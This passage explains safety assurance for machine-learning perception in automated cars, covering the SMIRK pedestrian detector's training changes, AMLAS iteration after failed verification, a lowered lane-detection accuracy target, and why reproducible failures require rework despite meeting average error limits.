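SMIRK's developers made several changes of this kind. Their first training images contained little except pedestrians and empty road, and they had to add cylinders before the network could distinguish people from simple shapes. The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. AMLAS allows developers to return to the training, the data or the requirements after a failed verification.

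Changing the target needs particular care because a lower target can turn a failure into a pass without making the car safer. Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues derived targets for a network that detects lane markings. They allowed for errors that persist over up to 143 consecutive frames and calculated a required accuracy of at least 97.3%. They then lowered the target to 88.9% after considering other safeguards and test results. The lower target allows about four times as many errors, and the paper does not show how much of this difference each safeguard makes up for.

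They also don't let a team use an average error rate to justify a reproducible failure, because the same input can cause that failure every time. If validation reveals such a failure, they require the team to go through the safety process again. For the illustrated car, a dark coat that reliably causes a collision must lead to a change even if the network still meets its 1% limit.
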